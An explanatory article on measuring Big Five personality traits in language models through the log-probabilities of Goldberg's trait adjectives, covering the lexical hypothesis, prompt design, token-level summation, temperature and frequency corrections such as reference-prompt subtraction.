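# Measuring Big Five personality traits in language models through the log-probabilities of trait adjectives

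## Trait words, the Big Five and word probabilities

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Given the text "My personality is best described as", a model might assign a probability of 0.4 per cent to "talkative" and 1.2 per cent to "quiet" (invented figures), making "quiet" three times as likely to come next. Psychologists place these words at opposite ends of one personality trait, extraversion, so comparing their probabilities gives a crude measure of that trait, and in this example the model scores on the introverted side.

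One pair of words in one sentence is weak evidence. "Quiet" may just be the more common word, and a different opening might reverse the order. The full method therefore uses many adjectives for each of five traits and many differently worded openings, or prompts. It produces an average for each trait and a measure of how much the result varies between prompts. Psychologists chose the adjectives decades ago for a different purpose, which affects how the results can be interpreted.

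### Where the trait words come from

A trait adjective, such as "kind" or "careless", describes a lasting tendency of a person. Psychologists began collecting these words because of the lexical hypothesis, the idea that languages develop single words for the personality differences that matter most in people's dealings with one another. Lewis Goldberg's *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who consulted a dictionary in the 1880s to estimate how many words English has for character.

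Single words also have a practical advantage over questionnaire statements, because the stock of words is finite. As Saucier and Goldberg (2001) point out in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, a researcher can at least argue that a sample of words represents the whole. It is hard to show that a selection of questionnaire statements is fair, since anyone can keep writing new ones.

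In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert extracted almost 18,000 terms for describing people from an unabridged English dictionary. They separated lasting traits ("sociable") from temporary states ("afraid") and mere evaluations ("worthy") (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008, *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*). That left about 4,500 trait words, many of them near-synonyms.

Researchers reduced these words to a few dimensions with a statistical technique called factor analysis. In an early study, published in 1934, L. L. Thurstone gave 60 common adjectives to 1,300 people and asked each of them to think of someone they knew well and underline every adjective they might use for that person. The correlation between two adjectives measures how far people who underline one also tend to underline the other. Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions that would reproduce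 the whole table of correlations. Each adjective gets a loading on each dimension, a number for how strongly the two are related. If people who underline "talkative" also tend to underline "bold" and "energetic" and to skip "quiet" and "shy", a single dimension can summarize all five words. Thurstone needed five dimensions for the 60 adjectives.

Thurstone's factors differed from today's five because his choice of words was too idiosyncratic. The modern set came from work on a list by Raymond Cattell, who had cut the 4,500 trait words to 35 variables, largely because factor analysis was so laborious in the 1940s. Cattell reported a dozen factors. Others who analysed his variables kept finding fewer, and in 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal analysed eight samples and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence".

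Goldberg tested whether the five factors depended on Cattell's choice of 35 variables, using people's ratings of themselves on 1,710 trait adjectives grouped by meaning. The same five factors came out first, and they hardly changed when the analysis allowed for more factors. A further study with 475 very common adjectives gave nearly the same result whether people rated themselves or their peers. These findings are good evidence that the five factors are not an artifact of Cattell's list, although the samples were modest. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) reports that the ratings on all 1,710 words come from roughly 300 undergraduates in the United States and Australia. Personality questionnaires built from theory also support the five dimensions, according to *An introduction to the five-factor model and its applications* (1992).

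Goldberg named them the Big Five. "Big" means that each dimension covers many narrower characteristics. Each dimension has a high pole and a low pole.

| Trait | Roughly | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | social energy and assertiveness | talkative, bold, energetic | quiet, shy, reserved |
| Agreeableness | warmth and consideration for others | kind, cooperative, warm | cold, rude, selfish |
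| Conscientiousness | order and dependability | organized, careful, thorough | careless, sloppy, disorganized |
| Neuroticism | proneness to worry and bad moods | anxious, moody, irritable | relaxed, unemotional, imperturbable |
| Openness | imagination and intellectual curiosity | creative, imaginative, philosophical | unimaginative, shallow, simple |

"High" and "low" are directions and imply no praise or blame. Most people, for example, would rather not be high in neuroticism, which some psychologists reverse and call emotional stability. Researchers have called the fifth trait culture, intellect and openness to experience, a disagreement that Goldberg considered something of a scientific embarrassment. What the trait covers also varies. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a description of an open person in its prompts that includes liberal political views, whereas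 the openness adjectives above are about intellect and imagination, so two measures of "openness" can give different results without either being faulty.

The sample words in the table all come from a list of 100 adjectives, usually called markers, that Goldberg published in 1992. Researchers agreed that there were five dimensions, but the exact position of each varied between studies, depending on the sample, the adjectives in the analysis and even whether people were rating friends or people they disliked. Goldberg compared this to early map-making, when cartographers had to settle on one of the many possible grids for the globe. Goldberg designed the markers as a step towards a common grid for personality and, as John and colleagues explain, kept only adjectives that belonged clearly to one factor. People rate each word separately on a nine-point scale, which UBC Sauder's *Trait Descriptive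 Adjectives (TDA)* describes as running from "extremely inaccurate" to "extremely accurate".

The list is a tool for people describing people, mostly in English. Saucier and Goldberg stress that trait words describe what observers can see and do not explain its causes. They also found that the Big Five fits some languages better than others. It appears most clearly in English and German, while Italian and Hungarian studies produced a different set of five, and the fifth trait has no agreed core across languages. The words can still be used on a language model, but the five-way sorting is a finding about human ratings, and somebody has to check whether it also holds for a model's probabilities.

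### How a model assigns probabilities to words

Rating forms are similar to language model prompts because a single adjective on a form already stands for a sentence. In Saucier and Goldberg's example, "courageous" means "I am typically courageous". A prompt such as "My personality is best described as" makes the sentence explicit. Cutler and Condon argue that ticking adjectives on Thurstone's checklist was functionally equivalent to producing a statement about personality, which would make the checklist data a small, tidy body of text.

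A person filling in a questionnaire can rate both "kind" and "creative" as extremely accurate, but a model's probabilities for the next piece of text must add up to one, so raising the probability of "kind" leaves less for other continuations. An adjective can therefore score low because the model treats it as a poor description, or because another word, which may not be a trait word, fits the sentence better.

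Language models work with tokens, which are short strings of characters, rather than whole words. Common words are often a single token, and rarer ones are split into several. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, splits "sophisticated" into "s", "oph", "istic" and "ated". Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop, along with older statistical models that estimated the same probabilities by counting short word sequences.

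Measuring a trait adjective requires no writing. The researcher supplies the word and reads off how probable it was. For a word of several tokens, that means multiplying the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end of the word. The products get very small very fast, so researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition:

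ln P(word | prompt) = ln P(token 1 | prompt) + ln P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

The result is the word's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the word is. A probability of 1 in 100 gives about −4.6, and 1 in a million gives about −13.8. The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities. In the opening example, "quiet" has a log-probability of about −4.4 and "talkative" about −5.5. The difference of 1.1 is the logarithm of three, so "quiet" is three times as likely.

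What these numbers reflect depends largely on how the model was trained. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text, usually from web pages, books and other writing. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both occur in real documents. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, is a pretrained model that has been trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Both kinds assign probabilities to tokens, so the adjective method works on both. However, a pretrained model continues "My personality is best described as" as text by an unknown writer, while for an instruction-tuned model the sentence can be the assistant's description of itself.

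### Questionnaires and their drawbacks

Researchers usually assess a model's personality with a questionnaire written for people. A common choice is the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". A typical prompt, reproduced in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025), includes a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with instructions to reply only with a number. Other prompts require a letter from A to E. Scoring follows the human practice described in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023). Each answer counts from one to five, statements that point towards the low pole of a trait are scored in reverse, and the trait's score is the mean.

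Questionnaires can also use log-probabilities. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models the 44-statement inventory and another with 300 statements, and found each answer by ranking the log-probabilities of the response options. The two methods therefore differ in whether they use the probability of a rating, such as "4", or of a trait adjective, such as "talkative".

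A questionnaire answer of "4" is meaningful only if the model links the digit to "agree" and "agree" to the statement, and either link can fail. A model might favour one digit or letter whatever the statement, or favour whichever option comes first. To work around this, *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM* (2025) gives its models each item in eight versions and averages the errors. The versions vary whether the question or the scale comes first, whether the options are numbers or letters, and which direction the scale runs. Measuring the probability of an adjective at the end of a sentence requires no scale or list of options. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) combines parts of both methods by keeping the questionnaire statements but leaving a gap in them, as in "I am {blank} the life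 of the party", so that the answer is part of the sentence.

The other argument for adjectives is that they may suit pretrained models better than questionnaires do. Serapio-García and colleagues found stronger evidence of reliable and valid questionnaire results in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. A pretrained model may handle "reply only with a number from 1 to 5" badly for reasons unrelated to personality, but its training prepared it to finish sentences. Pretrained models can still take multiple-choice tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) ran a personality test of eight thousand multiple-choice questions on them by taking whichever of the letters A to D had the highest log-probability, and repeated the questions in six formats. However, when such a test gives an odd result, it is hard to tell whether the trait or the model's handling of the letters produced it.

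Adjectives have their own problems. Common words tend to get higher probabilities than rare ones regardless of trait, and the wording of the prompt still affects the results. Single words are also less specific than statements; "sociable", for example, is much broader than "likes parties". And a researcher can compare a questionnaire score with the scores of thousands of people who answered the same items, but there is no human average for the log-probability of "kind". The argument for adjectives is that their problems differ from those of questionnaires and that some, especially the effect of word frequency, can be corrected.

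### Whose personality a score describes

If the opening prompt is changed from "My personality" to "The author's personality" and placed after a text, the same calculation gives a score for the text's author instead of the model. *LEX-EC* (2026) uses models in this way, asking them to classify the Big Five traits of writers, including students who had written self-introductions. Suh and colleagues, whose study is the best-documented use of adjective log-probabilities, also score people who wrote personal stories, not the model. Doing this well takes skill at judging people from their writing, which a model could have whatever its own tendencies were.

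A score can also describe a character that the model speaks as, which the prompt sometimes assigns. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) uses a prompt that lists a score for each trait and then describes the model as an agent with this personality. Serapio-García and colleagues used short biographies instead, with details such as a favourite food or a job at an animal shelter, so that repeated runs of the same test would give varied answers. The resulting scores are not facts about the underlying model.

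An instruction-tuned model with no biography in its prompt still answers as a character, normally the assistant its developer trained it to be. A tendency that the model attributes to itself in words is a stated disposition, whether or not the model acts that way. Log-probabilities give a graded measure of stated dispositions, because "careful" can become more likely as a self-description even if the model would still pick another word. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) examines stated dispositions on opposed pairs such as cruel and kind or obedient and rebellious, and compares them with the ways models misbehave.

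The term fits a pretrained model only loosely. "My personality is best described as" might come from a dating profile, a job application or the narrator of a novel, and the model's probabilities for the next word reflect all the people who could plausibly have written it. A high agreeableness score could mean little more than that people who write such sentences tend to call themselves kind.

A model may rate "careful" as a likely self-description and still not check its work. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that even consistent questionnaire answers about agreeableness may not reflect a tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks. A model's self-description may lack the connection to conduct that human ratings have. Thurstone's raters had watched the person they were underlining adjectives for, but a model completing a sentence about itself has no record of its past conduct in its context.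 Further training can also change how a model describes itself without much changing its behaviour.

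## Choosing the adjectives and the prompts

Measuring a model's stated dispositions takes a list of adjectives and a set of sentences for them to complete, and either can bias the result. A list with few good words for calm people measures calmness badly, and a sentence about "the author" measures something different from a sentence about "me".

### The 100 adjectives

Suh and colleagues use Goldberg's 100 markers, which they group by trait and pole. The table lists them all alphabetically within each pole.

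| Trait | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | active, assertive, bold, daring, energetic, extraverted, talkative, unrestrained, verbal, vigorous | bashful, inhibited, introverted, quiet, reserved, shy, timid, unadventurous, untalkative, withdrawn |
| Agreeableness | agreeable, considerate, cooperative, generous, helpful, kind, pleasant, sympathetic, trustful, warm | cold, demanding, distrustful, harsh, rude, selfish, uncharitable, uncooperative, unkind, unsympathetic |
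| Conscientiousness | careful, conscientious, efficient, neat, organized, practical, prompt, steady, systematic, thorough | careless, disorganized, haphazard, impractical, inconsistent, inefficient, negligent, sloppy, undependable, unsystematic |
| Neuroticism | anxious, emotional, envious, fearful, fretful, high-strung, insecure, irritable, jealous, moody, nervous, self-pitying, temperamental, touchy | imperturbable, relaxed, undemanding, unemotional, unenvious, unexcitable |
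| Openness | artistic, bright, complex, creative, deep, imaginative, innovative, intellectual, introspective, philosophical | imperceptive, shallow, simple, uncreative, unimaginative, uninquisitive, unintellectual, unintelligent, unreflective, unsophisticated |

Four of the traits have ten words at each pole, but Neuroticism has 14 at the high pole and only six at the low pole, and "calm" is not among them. Some of the six are odd choices. "Unenvious" had the lowest average probability of all 100 words in Suh and colleagues' measurements. An assistant that has learned to deny having feelings may give "unemotional" a higher probability for that reason, whether or not it is hard to upset.

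Having more high-pole words does not by itself raise the neuroticism score, because the score compares the average of one pole with the average of the other. But the average for the low, calm pole is less reliable, because one odd word makes up a sixth of it and only a fourteenth of the high-pole average.

The list also has more negative prefixes at the low poles. They begin 26 of the 46 low-pole words, such as "unsympathetic", "disorganized" and "inefficient", but only two of the 54 high-pole words ("insecure" and "unrestrained"). This hardly matters on a rating form, where a person who sees "unsystematic" only has to pick a number. But a language model learns its probabilities from what people write, and people seldom write "unsystematic". They are more likely to call someone messy or "not very organized". Low-pole words therefore tend to get lower probabilities, and without a correction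 for word frequency, a model would tend to look more agreeable, conscientious, open and neurotic than it would on a list of equally common words. The size of the problem also varies by trait, since eight of the ten low-pole words for openness are negated forms, but only two of the ten for extraversion.

Some trait adjectives have other meanings. "Prompt", "deep" and "complex" are also ordinary words for things other than people, and in a sentence about a computer program, "efficient" may describe the software. Including the word "personality" in the sentence helps.

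### Other lists

A researcher who wants the same number of terms at each pole can use *LMLPA* (2024), which describes a personality test for language models and lists 50 pairs of opposites, ten for each trait. Its terms for the low pole of neuroticism include "calm", "stable", "contented" and "secure". The table labels this pole "positive", so anyone who copies the columns without checking will score neuroticism backwards. The list also includes the phrases "at ease" and "not envious", which do not fit a sentence that calls for a single adjective.

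Serapio-García and colleagues compiled 104 adjectives to shape a model's personality rather than measure it. They put the adjectives in the prompt, then measured the resulting personality with a questionnaire. They started from a Goldberg list of 70 adjectives in opposed pairs and matched these to the 30 narrower characteristics that their 300-statement questionnaire covers. A psychometrician added adjectives where the list had gaps. They varied the strength with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", which gave nine levels for each trait. For example, a prompt for slightly low extraversion describes the speaker with phrases such as "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent".

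The prompts worked well. In 11 of 12 models, the correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score averaged at least 0.80. With GPT-4o, the median extraversion score went from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is good evidence that such models connect the adjectives with the right traits. It doesn't show which adjectives a model would use to describe itself without such prompts, since a model that can act both shy and bold when prompted may be neither by default.

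The 104 adjectives have both strengths and weaknesses as a scoring list. They form 52 pairs, with nine to 12 for each trait, and the low pole of neuroticism has ten entries, including "patient", "happy" and "level-headed". But roughly half the low-pole entries in this list too are negated forms, and some entries are phrases, such as "artistically unappreciative". The list also broadens two traits by including "honest" and "moral" under agreeableness and "socially progressive" under openness. Developers train assistants to be honest, so a model could score as more agreeable on this list than on Goldberg's 100 markers without describing itself as any warmer.

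The choice of list may matter less for how the adjectives group together, since Cutler and Condon found much the same structure with different sets, but it can still affect whether a model scores high or low on a trait. A reasonable approach is to keep the 100 markers for comparison with earlier work and to score neuroticism a second time with a balanced list. If the model scores high in neuroticism on one list and low on the other, the result depends on the choice of list.

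### A prompt about the author of a story

The prompt that Suh and colleagues use begins with a personal story, then asks for a single adjective to describe the author's personality. It ends with the start of an answer, "A single adjective that describes the personality of the author is", followed by an opening quotation mark.

After "is" and an opening quotation mark, little besides an adjective makes sense. Without the mark, a model might continue with "that", "probably" or "very", each of which would take probability away from the adjectives. The mark can also affect how a word splits into tokens, because many tokenizers attach a preceding space to the first token of a word, and a word that follows a quotation mark has no such space. All the prompts in a set should therefore end in the same way.

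Suh and colleagues kept this wording fixed for both pretrained and instruction-tuned models and varied the stories. GPT-4 had written the 208 stories in the role of characters with assigned traits. The collection leaves out stories that mention those traits explicitly, so the model being measured had to infer the author's personality from events and style. When the subject is the model itself, there is no story, so the prompts have to vary instead.

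### From the author to the model

Without the story, "the author" refers to nobody. The obvious replacement is the first person, as in "A single adjective that describes my personality is", but then it is unclear who "my" refers to.

For an instruction-tuned model, whom "my" refers to depends partly on the chat template, the fixed layout of the conversations used to train it, which has special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If the researcher puts the sentence at the start of the assistant's turn, "my" means the assistant. Without the markers, the sentence is plain text that anyone could have written, although a heavily trained assistant may still complete it much as it would in a conversation. A pretrained model has not normally learned the template, so researchers comparing a model before and after instruction tuning should run the plain version on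 both. They can also run the tuned model with the template as a separate measurement.

Third-person prompts are ambiguous in a different way. "The assistant's personality" clearly refers to the AI in a chat, but in a novel an assistant is usually someone who works in a shop or an office, so a pretrained model may well give the profile of a helpful junior employee. "This language model's personality" avoids this ambiguity, but the resulting profile reflects whatever people have written about language models.

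A prompt can also ask for other people's opinions, as in "People who know me would describe my personality as". Psychologists can check a human subject's answer against what friends and colleagues say. A model produces both the self-description and the imagined opinions, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Comparing them can still be informative, because if the model favors more flattering adjectives when the prompt mentions other people, some of the modesty in its self-description was politeness.

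Caron and Srivastava (2023), in *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models*, gave a 50-item questionnaire to two early pretrained models, BERT and GPT-2. They left a gap in each statement and compared five adverbs that could fill it, from "never" (one point) to "always" (five points). They chose adverbs because standard answers such as "slightly agree" vary in their number of tokens. BERT can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence directly. GPT-2 works from left to right, so they compared the probability of the whole sentence with each adverb in place. In this format the statement fixes the trait and the model supplies only a frequency, whereas in the adjective method the missing word names the trait. Some of the completed sentences were clumsy, such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself".

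Those statements all began with "I", and GPT-2 scored at the 71st percentile of human respondents for emotional stability. In an earlier version of the study, *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, the researchers also replaced "I" with common American first names, such as David. GPT-2's emotional stability fell to the 35th percentile with men's names and the 43rd with women's. Its scores on the other four traits also fell, but by less.

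The model was the same each time. The sentences with names are about David, but it is far from obvious that the sentences with "I" are about GPT-2. Some of the drop may come from the rewording itself rather than the change in who is described, since any rewording can move a score. To find out how much, one would need to score several paraphrases of the "I" sentences and see how far the scores move when the speaker stays the same.

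The text before the gap also affects the scores. When Caron and Srivastava placed a single completed statement before the questionnaire, such as "I am never the life of the party", the scores usually shifted in the direction of that statement. Some of this was probably copying, because one of the questions was the same statement with its adverb missing. The effect was smaller, but still present, when they discounted that question. Prompts for measurement should therefore contain no trait words and as few hints as possible. For example, "My friends enjoy my company because I am" would make "kind" more likely than "cold" in almost any model.

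### A sample prompt set

Each prompt's wording sets a speaker and a subject, so the choice of prompts determines whose personality the average describes. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the speaker separately from the wording. They used 50 short biographies to change the speaker, and five introductions and five ways of presenting the answer scale to change only the wording. Combining these gave 1,250 versions of the test.

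The set below applies the same separation to trait adjectives, for an instruction-tuned model. The user's turn always contains the request "Complete the sentence with a single adjective." The assistant's turn starts with the sentence in the table and an opening quotation mark.

| | Sentence | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single adjective that describes my personality is | nothing (starting point) |
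| 2 | The adjective that best fits my personality is | wording |
| 3 | In one word, my personality is | wording |
| 4 | If I had to pick one adjective for my personality, it would be | wording |
| 5 | A single adjective that describes the assistant's personality is | first person to third person |
| 6 | A single adjective that others would use to describe my personality is | whose opinion it is |
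| 7 | A single adjective that describes the average person's personality is | who is being described |
| 8 | The starting sentence and the request as plain text, with no chat template | who is speaking |
| 9 | A single adjective that describes my personality when a user insults me is | situation |
| 10 | A single adjective that describes my personality during a long, repetitive task is | situation |

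The first four sentences are paraphrases. They have the same speaker and subject and describe no particular situation, so differences between their scores show how sensitive the scores are to wording. Their average is the one to report as the assistant's mean profile.

The other six sentences each make one change to the starting sentence. The third-person version tests whether the profile depends on the assistant speaking as "I", and the version about other people's opinions tests for modesty or boasting. The plain-text version shows how much of the profile comes from the chat setting. The two situations test whether the model describes itself the same way under pressure or boredom as it does in general. A drop in agreeableness after an insult would not mean the method is faulty, since people also describe themselves differently in different situations.

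The sentence about the average person is a control. If the profile it produces matches the assistant's, the scores probably reflect how the model uses personality words to describe anyone, and there is little reason to call them the assistant's own.

Averaging all ten sentences would be a mistake because the result would blend an assistant, an average human and the unknown writer of a piece of plain text. The spread would also combine sensitivity to wording with real differences between the three. A gap between the first-person and third-person sentences, for example, is informative only if it is clearly larger than the gaps between the paraphrases, and even then it rests on one sentence of each kind. A more careful study would write all seven conditions (the starting point and the six changes) in four wordings each. With 100 adjectives, those 28 prompts would require 2,800 log-probabilities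 per model, which is a modest amount of computing.

A pretrained model has no assistant for "my" to refer to, so the table would need changes. The researcher can name a speaker, such as the writer of a job application or a dating profile, and write paraphrases of the prompt for each speaker.

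## Turning token probabilities into a score for each adjective

Computing the log-probability of an adjective such as "kind" or "unsophisticated" is mostly a matter of adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. Making the results comparable across adjectives is harder, because a model gives "unenvious" a tiny probability in almost any sentence, no matter whom it describes.

### Adding up the tokens

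Take the four tokens of "sophisticated", the example that Suh and colleagues give. (Goldberg's list has only "unsophisticated", but the calculation is the same.) With invented values, the sum looks like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | s | −3.2 | 4% |
| prompt + s | oph | −1.1 | 33% |
| prompt + soph | istic | −0.2 | 82% |
| prompt + sophistic | ated | −0.1 | 90% |
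| **Whole word** | | **−4.6** | **1%** |

In "sophisticated", the token "istic" is the obvious continuation after "soph", though it would be a very unlikely start to a word. Most of the adjective's negative log-probability therefore comes from its first two tokens, "s" and "oph". The log-probability of the first token alone would be a poor substitute for the sum over all the tokens, because "s" also starts "selfish", "sloppy" and "steady".

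Because the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, the researcher has to score "kind" without a space in front. Many tokenizers have a separate token for "kind" with a leading space, and that token gets a very low probability right after an opening quotation mark.

The end of the word causes a subtler error. Most tokenizers attach a space to the front of the next word, so a word's tokens don't show where it ends. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, point out that the usual sum for "mark" in "She saw the mark" wrongly includes the probability of "marker". Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, use the sentence "I was a matron in France". "Matron" starts with the token "mat", so the usual sum can never score "matron" above "mat", even though "I was a mat in France" is nonsense. They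 also prove that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than one. Both papers fix the problem by including the probability that a new word starts next.

Suh and colleagues describe summing the log-probabilities of only the adjective's own tokens, which gives the log-probability that the answer begins with the adjective. For "kind", this includes answers such as "kinder" and "kind-hearted". If the adjective follows an opening quotation mark, adding the log-probability of the closing mark excludes these longer words. Tokenizers often merge the closing mark with a comma or full stop, so the researcher should sum the probabilities of all the tokens that could close the quotation and use the log of that total.

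Leaving out the closing mark probably matters little. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier linguistic analyses with correct word probabilities, the measurements changed slightly but the conclusions held. The omission matters even less if the researcher later subtracts a score obtained with another prompt, because the closing mark's contribution cancels when "kind" is equally likely to be the whole answer under both prompts.

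### Temperature

Programs that generate text have a temperature setting, T, which divides the model's raw token scores before the program turns them into probabilities. At T = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. Lower temperatures favor the tokens that were already likely. Suh and colleagues give a formula for converting between temperatures. Starting from log-probabilities LP at T = 1, it becomes:

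LP at temperature T = LP(token) / T − ln Σ exp(LP(i) / T)

The sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. Suppose there were only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would change these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Halving the temperature doubles every difference in log-probability, so the difference between the top two tokens would go from 1.25 to 2.5.

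A study run at T = 0.5 could therefore report a much more pronounced personality than a study of the same model at T = 1. Suh and colleagues use T = 1, the sensible default, for their main results. Converting results from another temperature requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, because each token's log-probability has to be converted before the log-probabilities are summed for the word.

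### Why raw scores mislead

Suh and colleagues measured the log-probabilities of all 100 adjectives on their 208 stories with the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B. "Introverted" had the highest mean, at −5.7, and "unenvious" the lowest, at −20.0. The gap of 14.3 means that "introverted" was about 1.6 million times as likely as "unenvious".

This mostly reflects how often people write each word, rather than the personalities assigned to the stories' writers, which covered both ends of every trait. Suh and colleagues argue that the useful information is in the differences between stories. "Unenvious" is always improbable, but more so for some writers than for others.

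*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider problem that frequency is part of. Different wordings of the same idea have to share a limited amount of probability. In its example, a multiple-choice question asks what a person who wants to get into water should use. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of the probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" can then get less probability than "puddle", a wrong option.

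Trait adjectives have the same problem. "Disorganized" competes with "messy", "chaotic" and "scatterbrained", none of which are among the 100 markers.

### Ways to correct the scores

One common correction is to divide a log-probability by the number of tokens. This is reasonable for sentences, which otherwise score lower simply for being longer. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a formula called SLOR that adjusts for word frequency as well:

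SLOR = (ln P(sentence from the model) − ln P(sentence from word frequencies alone)) / length

Researchers used it in 2017 to predict which sentences people would find natural. A formula that adjusts only for length worked better for later models.

For adjectives, dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens favors words that the tokenizer splits into many predictable pieces, because the later tokens of a long word are often just the rest of its spelling. The resulting scores can therefore reflect the tokenizer more than personality. For example, "sophisticated", with four tokens and a total log-probability of −4.6, gets a score of −1.15. A one-token word such as "kind", with a log-probability of −3.0, gets a score of −3.0 and ranks lower, although it is about five times as likely.

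Another option is to renormalize within the list by dividing each adjective's probability by the total for all 100, so that the probabilities add up to one. This subtracts the same number from every adjective's log-probability, so "introverted" stays 14.3 above "unenvious" and the frequency problem remains. Renormalizing is mainly useful for comparing two prompts when the list's total probability differs between them, say 30 per cent in one and 3 per cent in the other.

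Centring corrects for word frequency. For each adjective, the researcher subtracts its mean log-probability over all contexts from its log-probability in each one. If "unenvious" averages −20.0 over the stories and gets −18.5 for one of them, its centred score for that story is +1.5. Suh and colleagues centre their scores before looking for the main dimensions in them.

The remaining method is to subtract the adjective's log-probability under a reference prompt, a neutral sentence that says nothing about the person or model in question. The result is the corrected score:

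corrected score = ln P(adjective | test prompt) − ln P(adjective | reference prompt)

This is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely one thing becomes given another. For the second term, Holtzman and colleagues used the text's probability after a short phrase from the same kind of task, usually the end of the prompt. They didn't use its probability with no prompt because they found that such estimates varied wildly, since models do not learn to produce isolated fragments of text. For example, to score "it was 3 AM" as an ending for "The bar closed because", they took its log-probability after the full prompt and subtracted its log-probability after "because" alone.

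The following invented figures show how much the correction can change:

| Adjective | Test prompt | Reference prompt | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | −6.0 | −7.5 | +1.5 |
| unenvious | −18.0 | −20.5 | +2.5 |

"Kind" scores far higher than "unenvious" before the correction but lower after it, because the test prompt makes "kind" about 4.5 times as likely as the reference does and "unenvious" 12 times as likely. The model would still almost never call itself unenvious. A corrected score measures how much a prompt changes an adjective's probability from its usual level, and for very rare words that level is itself uncertain. Holtzman and colleagues note that probabilities are poorly calibrated at the unlikely end of the distribution.

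Their tests on multiple-choice questions give the method decent but mixed support. With the largest GPT-3 model, subtracting a reference raised accuracy from 33 to 58 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61 to 67 per cent on a set of common-sense questions. It lowered accuracy from 74 to 63 per cent on ARC-Easy, another science set.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that the correction helped when the prompt did not list the possible answers, as the adjective prompts do not. When the prompt did list them, the correction generally hurt the models that benefited from seeing the list. The researchers also expect it to be less useful for instruction-tuned models. But the study used only questions with right answers, so its results are only indirect evidence about self-descriptions.

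The closest precedent with trait adjectives comes from research on prejudice. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, in prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". They scored each adjective by the logarithm of its probability after the African American English version divided by its probability after the standard version. This is a corrected score with the standard English text as the reference, and they prove that it does not depend on how probable the adjective is in a neutral context. Their scores describe what models associate with speakers of a dialect rather than the models' own dispositions.

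In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) applied a similar method to ten models and four varieties of English. As a check, they replaced the dialect text with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. The adjective scores still changed, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger. A study of self-descriptions could compare two reference prompts that differ in some irrelevant way to see how large a corrected score has to be to be meaningful.

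They also found that opposite adjectives can rise together. When the models judged a possible roommate who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" rose by 0.35 and "quiet" by 0.33. A positive corrected score for "quiet" is therefore weak evidence of introversion until the researcher has checked the score for "talkative".

Abdullah and Orji divided their log-probabilities by the number of tokens before subtracting. This is unnecessary for single adjectives, since a word has the same tokens under both prompts, and it can distort the result. If a prompt raises the log-probability of "sophisticated", a four-token word, by 2.0, with nearly all of the rise on the first token, dividing by four reduces the rise to 0.5. A one-token word with the same rise would keep the full 2.0.

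### Why a profile needs a fixed reference

Centring and subtracting a reference both remove the effect of word frequency, but they suit different questions. Suh and colleagues compare authors, and each context in their data is a story by a different author. The average over contexts is therefore a natural zero point, and a positive score for "kind" means that the author seems kinder than average.

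In a study of one model, the contexts are different wordings of a question about the same subject, and the average over them is the result the researcher wants. Suppose that "kind" gets these log-probabilities under four paraphrases:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −5.8 | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.9 | −6.0 |
| Centred | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
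| Minus a reference of −7.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.5 |

Centring makes the scores average zero for any adjective and any model, so a model that described itself as kind in every prompt would get the same flat profile as one that always described itself as cruel. Subtracting a fixed reference instead preserves this difference in averages. The spread is the same either way, because subtracting a constant does not change the differences between scores.

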